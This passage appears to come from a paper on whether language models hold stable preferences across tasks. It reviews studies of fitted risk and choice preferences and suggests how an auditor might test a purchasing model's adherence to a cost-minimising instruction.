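By this test, the objection is overstated. The preferences that Abels and colleagues fitted predicted choices in new scenarios, and the fitted models usually transferred between games with different rules. Buchanan and Foster also found orderly risk preferences, apart from effects that matter mainly when two options are close in value. These results would be unlikely if the responses came only from the wording of each prompt.

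But the tests don't cover the kind of change that the objection is mostly about. New scenarios changed the numbers but kept the same description of each game and the same wording for each persona. The questionnaires changed both the text and the kind of task, and the prediction failed on them. The evidence therefore supports objectives that hold across similar tasks under the same instructions, but not a single objective that a model keeps across different kinds of task.

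If an operator has told a language model that buys parts to minimise costs, an auditor can test how well it follows that instruction by observing its choices in simulated purchases with different prices and suppliers. The auditor should also reword the instruction and reorder the list of suppliers, because existing studies give little assurance that the result would stay the same. The model's answers to a questionnaire about cost and loyalty would be a poor substitute for these tests.
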